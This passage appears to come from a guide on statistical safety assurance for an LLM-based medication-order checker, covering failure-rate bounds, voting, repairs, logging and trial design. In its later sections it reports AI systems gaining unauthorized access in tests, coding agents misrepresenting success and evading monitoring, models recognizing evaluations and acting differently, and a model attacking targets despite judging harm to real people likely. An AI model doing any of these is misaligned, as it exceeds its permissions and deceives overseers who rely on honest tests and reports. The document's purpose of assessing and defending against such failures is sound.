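| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the intended scope | 0.15% |
| A check during operation catches at least 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| GPS detects about half of the out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The second and third rows come from the bound

t(1 − o − d) + o,

where t is the upper bound from testing, o is the probability of an out-of-scope use and d is the share of failures that the check catches. Kläs and colleagues count every undetected out-of-scope use as a failure and assume that every wrong label hides one.

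These assumptions are demanding for the medication checker. If the pharmacists' answer key is wrong on one order in 1,000, those errors alone use up the whole target, so no test result can show that the checker meets it. The same happens if one order in 1,000 on an adult ward is for a child and nothing detects it. A second pharmacist should therefore check the answer key, and the software should check the patient's age before the model sees the order.

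### Whether numbers distract from causes

Khlaaf objected that failure rates do nothing to uncover design problems. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) keeps the numerical target but argues that a measured failure rate is typically not enough to show that a system meets it. Failures in machine learning depend on triggering conditions, and nobody can fully describe how often those conditions arise in a complex setting such as road traffic. Burton therefore asks for further evidence about the model's weaknesses and how well later checks stop its errors.

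The requirements can also limit how failures are distributed, for example by capping the number in a row. Without such a limit, the checker could meet the hospital's average target and still be wrong every morning about a dialysis patient who has the same order every day. Burton expects that many applications will have no convincing safety argument unless developers narrow the scope or accept that the function will sometimes be unavailable.

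A failure rate belongs in the safety case, although Burton is right that it is weak evidence on its own. A random sample from the operational profile gives a correct average even when failures are spread unevenly. Without that average, the assessor cannot tell when the repairs are sufficient. Fixing the abbreviation is good engineering and removes a known cause of failure, but with one run per order, about 39 verdicts per 1,000 would still be wrong.

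### Why each repair reopens the evidence

When a programmer changes the dose checker's limit for a drug from 40 mg to 4 mg, the change affects only orders for that drug between those doses. The programmer can also search the code for anything else that uses the number. With a language model, there is no guarantee that a change will affect only the intended orders, because a new sentence in the system prompt becomes part of the input for every order, and further training can change all the weights.

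Suppose the hospital adds a sentence to the prompt explaining kidney abbreviations, instead of using a separate program to expand them. On the 14 affected orders in 1,000, p(x) falls from 0.95 to 0.01. On the 900 easiest orders, it rises from 0.01 to 0.03. With one run per order, wrong verdicts rise from 52 to 57 per 1,000, but a test of only the affected orders would show just the improvement. The separate program is the safer repair because orders without the abbreviation reach the model unchanged, so the earlier evidence about them still applies.

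Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as a repair and say that evidence is no longer valid once the model, its document collection or its tools change. They want developers to document each change, including changes to the prompt, and retest the affected parts, which could be all of them after retraining.

The assessor can look for damage by running the old and new versions on the original 1,000 orders, 20 times each. On the 900 easiest orders, failures would rise from about 180 to 540. The increase would be obvious in the total, even though a typical order would show no failures in either test. But the developers designed the repair around failures in this sample, so the assessor has to measure the new failure rate on fresh orders.

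If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital should suspend the safety case until the assessor has repeated the tests.

### What to record in use

The hospital can calculate a failure rate only if it records how many orders the checker processed. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports of disengagements, in which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had the most disengagements of four companies, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 disengagements, at a rate of 0.593 per 1,000 miles.

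Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. The checker's failures could cluster in the same way.

To tell intermittent from persistent failures, the log needs more than the final verdict. For each order, it should contain:

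- the exact text the model received, after any changes by other software
- the model version, prompt, sampling settings, seeds and time
- all five votes and the result from the dose table
- the pharmacist's decision, if there was one.

When somebody finds a wrong verdict, the assessor reruns the stored text 20 times with new seeds. If the verdict is wrong 19 times, the assessor then searches for the trigger. If it is wrong six times, the assessor should check whether the voting scheme would normally have caught the error.

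When all five runs agree on a wrong acceptance, there is no warning, so pharmacists should also review a random sample of accepted orders. If the checker failed at exactly the target rate, it would give about 350 wrong verdicts a year, and a review of a random 2% of all orders would find only about seven of them. The hospital therefore also needs incident reports from the wards.

How many incidents a search finds also depends on which logs it covers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorized access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

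Records of ordinary use can provide actual failure rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in about 2%.

Some developers use a second model to monitor an agent's actions and reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A hospital should therefore not let such a monitor replace the pharmacists' reviews.

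### Tests that the model recognizes

A test supports a claim about use only if p(x) is the same in both. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. If recognizing a test changes the model's behavior, the cues that reveal the test act like a trigger phrase that appears in every test and never in use. Repeating the test would then give a more precise estimate of the failure rate during testing, which can differ from the rate in use.

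Noticing a test does not always change a model's behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Its success rate moved in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

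*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a bias in the other direction, in a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so this result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

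An assessor cannot assume that test recognition makes a model look safer, and cannot correct for it without knowing the size of the effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost no estimates of this effect for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts.

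Bad behavior still counts against a model when it thinks it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of alignment failure whether or not the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

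More realistic tests help. UK AISI's simulation of a coding agent at work inside an AI company substantially reduced how often models considered that they were being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether models could tell evaluation from deployment, and other assessors could do the same before relying on a test. For the medication checker, a simpler solution is to run it on the hospital's live orders, through the live software, while pharmacists continue to decide every order. Nothing in the text then marks an order as a test.

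### Failure rates in developers' risk reports

Anthropic's published assessments describe the gravest risks in words rather than rates. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". It separately assesses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, much as a safety case would treat a failure with a trigger. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

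Verbal ratings are reasonable when nobody has counted an event and testing could not show that it is rare enough. But a reader cannot tell how much the risk rose when a rating changed from "very low" to "low", or what evidence would raise the rating again.

The *Risk Report* supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, each of which concludes only that this misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Combining them into a stronger conclusion is like multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, and is justified only to the extent that the arguments do not share a weakness. One shared weakness could be evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could undermine both the assessment and the favorable record of earlier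 models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

Wrong verdicts on medication orders are common enough to count, so the hospital's safety case should give a number.

### The decision on the medication checker

Voting alone cannot meet the target of one wrong verdict per 1,000 orders, because the persistent group accounts for 20 wrong verdicts per 1,000 however many votes the software takes. Even without that group, the orders with a p(x) of 0.30 would need 29 votes each to bring their share down to 0.93 per 1,000.

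It is better to make five runs and send the order to a pharmacist unless all five agree. This also leaves more room for errors in the estimates of p(x). If an order's p(x) is really 0.60, a majority vote of five gets it wrong 68% of the time, but all five runs are wrong only 8% of the time.

The table shows wrong verdicts per 1,000 orders as the hospital adds each measure. The first total includes 9 wrong verdicts on the easiest orders, and voting eliminates almost all of these.

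| Measure, added to those above | From orders with p(x) of 0.30 | From orders with p(x) of 0.95 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 24 | 19 | 52 |
| Majority vote of five | 13 | 20 | 33 |
| Pharmacist decides every split vote | 0.2 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Program expands kidney abbreviations | 0.2 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Pharmacist decides all dialysis orders | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Dose table blocks half of the unexplained failures | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

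The orders with a p(x) of 0.30 therefore need to be referred when the five runs disagree, the abbreviated diagnoses need to be fixed, and the dialysis orders need to be excluded. About 120 orders in 1,000 go to a pharmacist, in addition to those that all five runs flag.

The estimate of 0.6 is below the target, but it depends on a rate of only one unexplained persistent failure per 1,000 orders. Finding one such order in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.6 per 1,000, so the estimate doesn't yet prove that the system meets the target. The hospital should therefore freeze the complete system and run it on live orders while pharmacists still decide all of them.

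If the assessor reserves 0.2 per 1,000 for undetected out-of-scope orders and errors in the answer key, the trial has to show a rate of at most 0.8 per 1,000. At 40 orders an hour, a 90-day trial covers 86,400 orders, and the system passes at 95% confidence if it gives no more than 55 wrong verdicts. A system with a true rate of 0.58 per 1,000 would pass about 78% of the time. In a 30-day trial, the limit would be 14 wrong verdicts, and the same system would pass only about 30% of the time. If many of the orders are daily repeats for the same patients, the trial has to last longer.

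The hospital should not yet let the checker accept orders without a pharmacist. If the system passes the trial, the hospital can approve that exact version for adult patients who are not on dialysis.

### Faults a reviewer should look for

- **Repeats counted as orders.** The sample size is the number of runs, and the confidence interval is suspiciously narrow.
- **A vote calculated from the average.** The case puts 5.2% into the voting formula, or multiplies the failure rates of two models without measuring how often they fail together.
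- **Persistent failures described as noise.** The case attributes wrong verdicts to sampling, but nobody reran those orders.
- **A repair tested on the failures that prompted it.** The final failure rate comes from orders the developers had already seen.
- **Evidence older than the system.** The prompt, model version or temperature changed after the test.
- **A restriction that exists only on paper.** The case excludes dialysis patients, but no software stops their orders from reaching the model.
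- **Referral treated as free of error.** If pharmacists decide 1% of the 120 referred orders wrongly, they add 1.2 errors per 1,000, more than the checker's entire target.
- **No way to discover wrong acceptances.** Pharmacists review only flagged orders and split votes, so a low number of reported failures may mean only that nobody looked.
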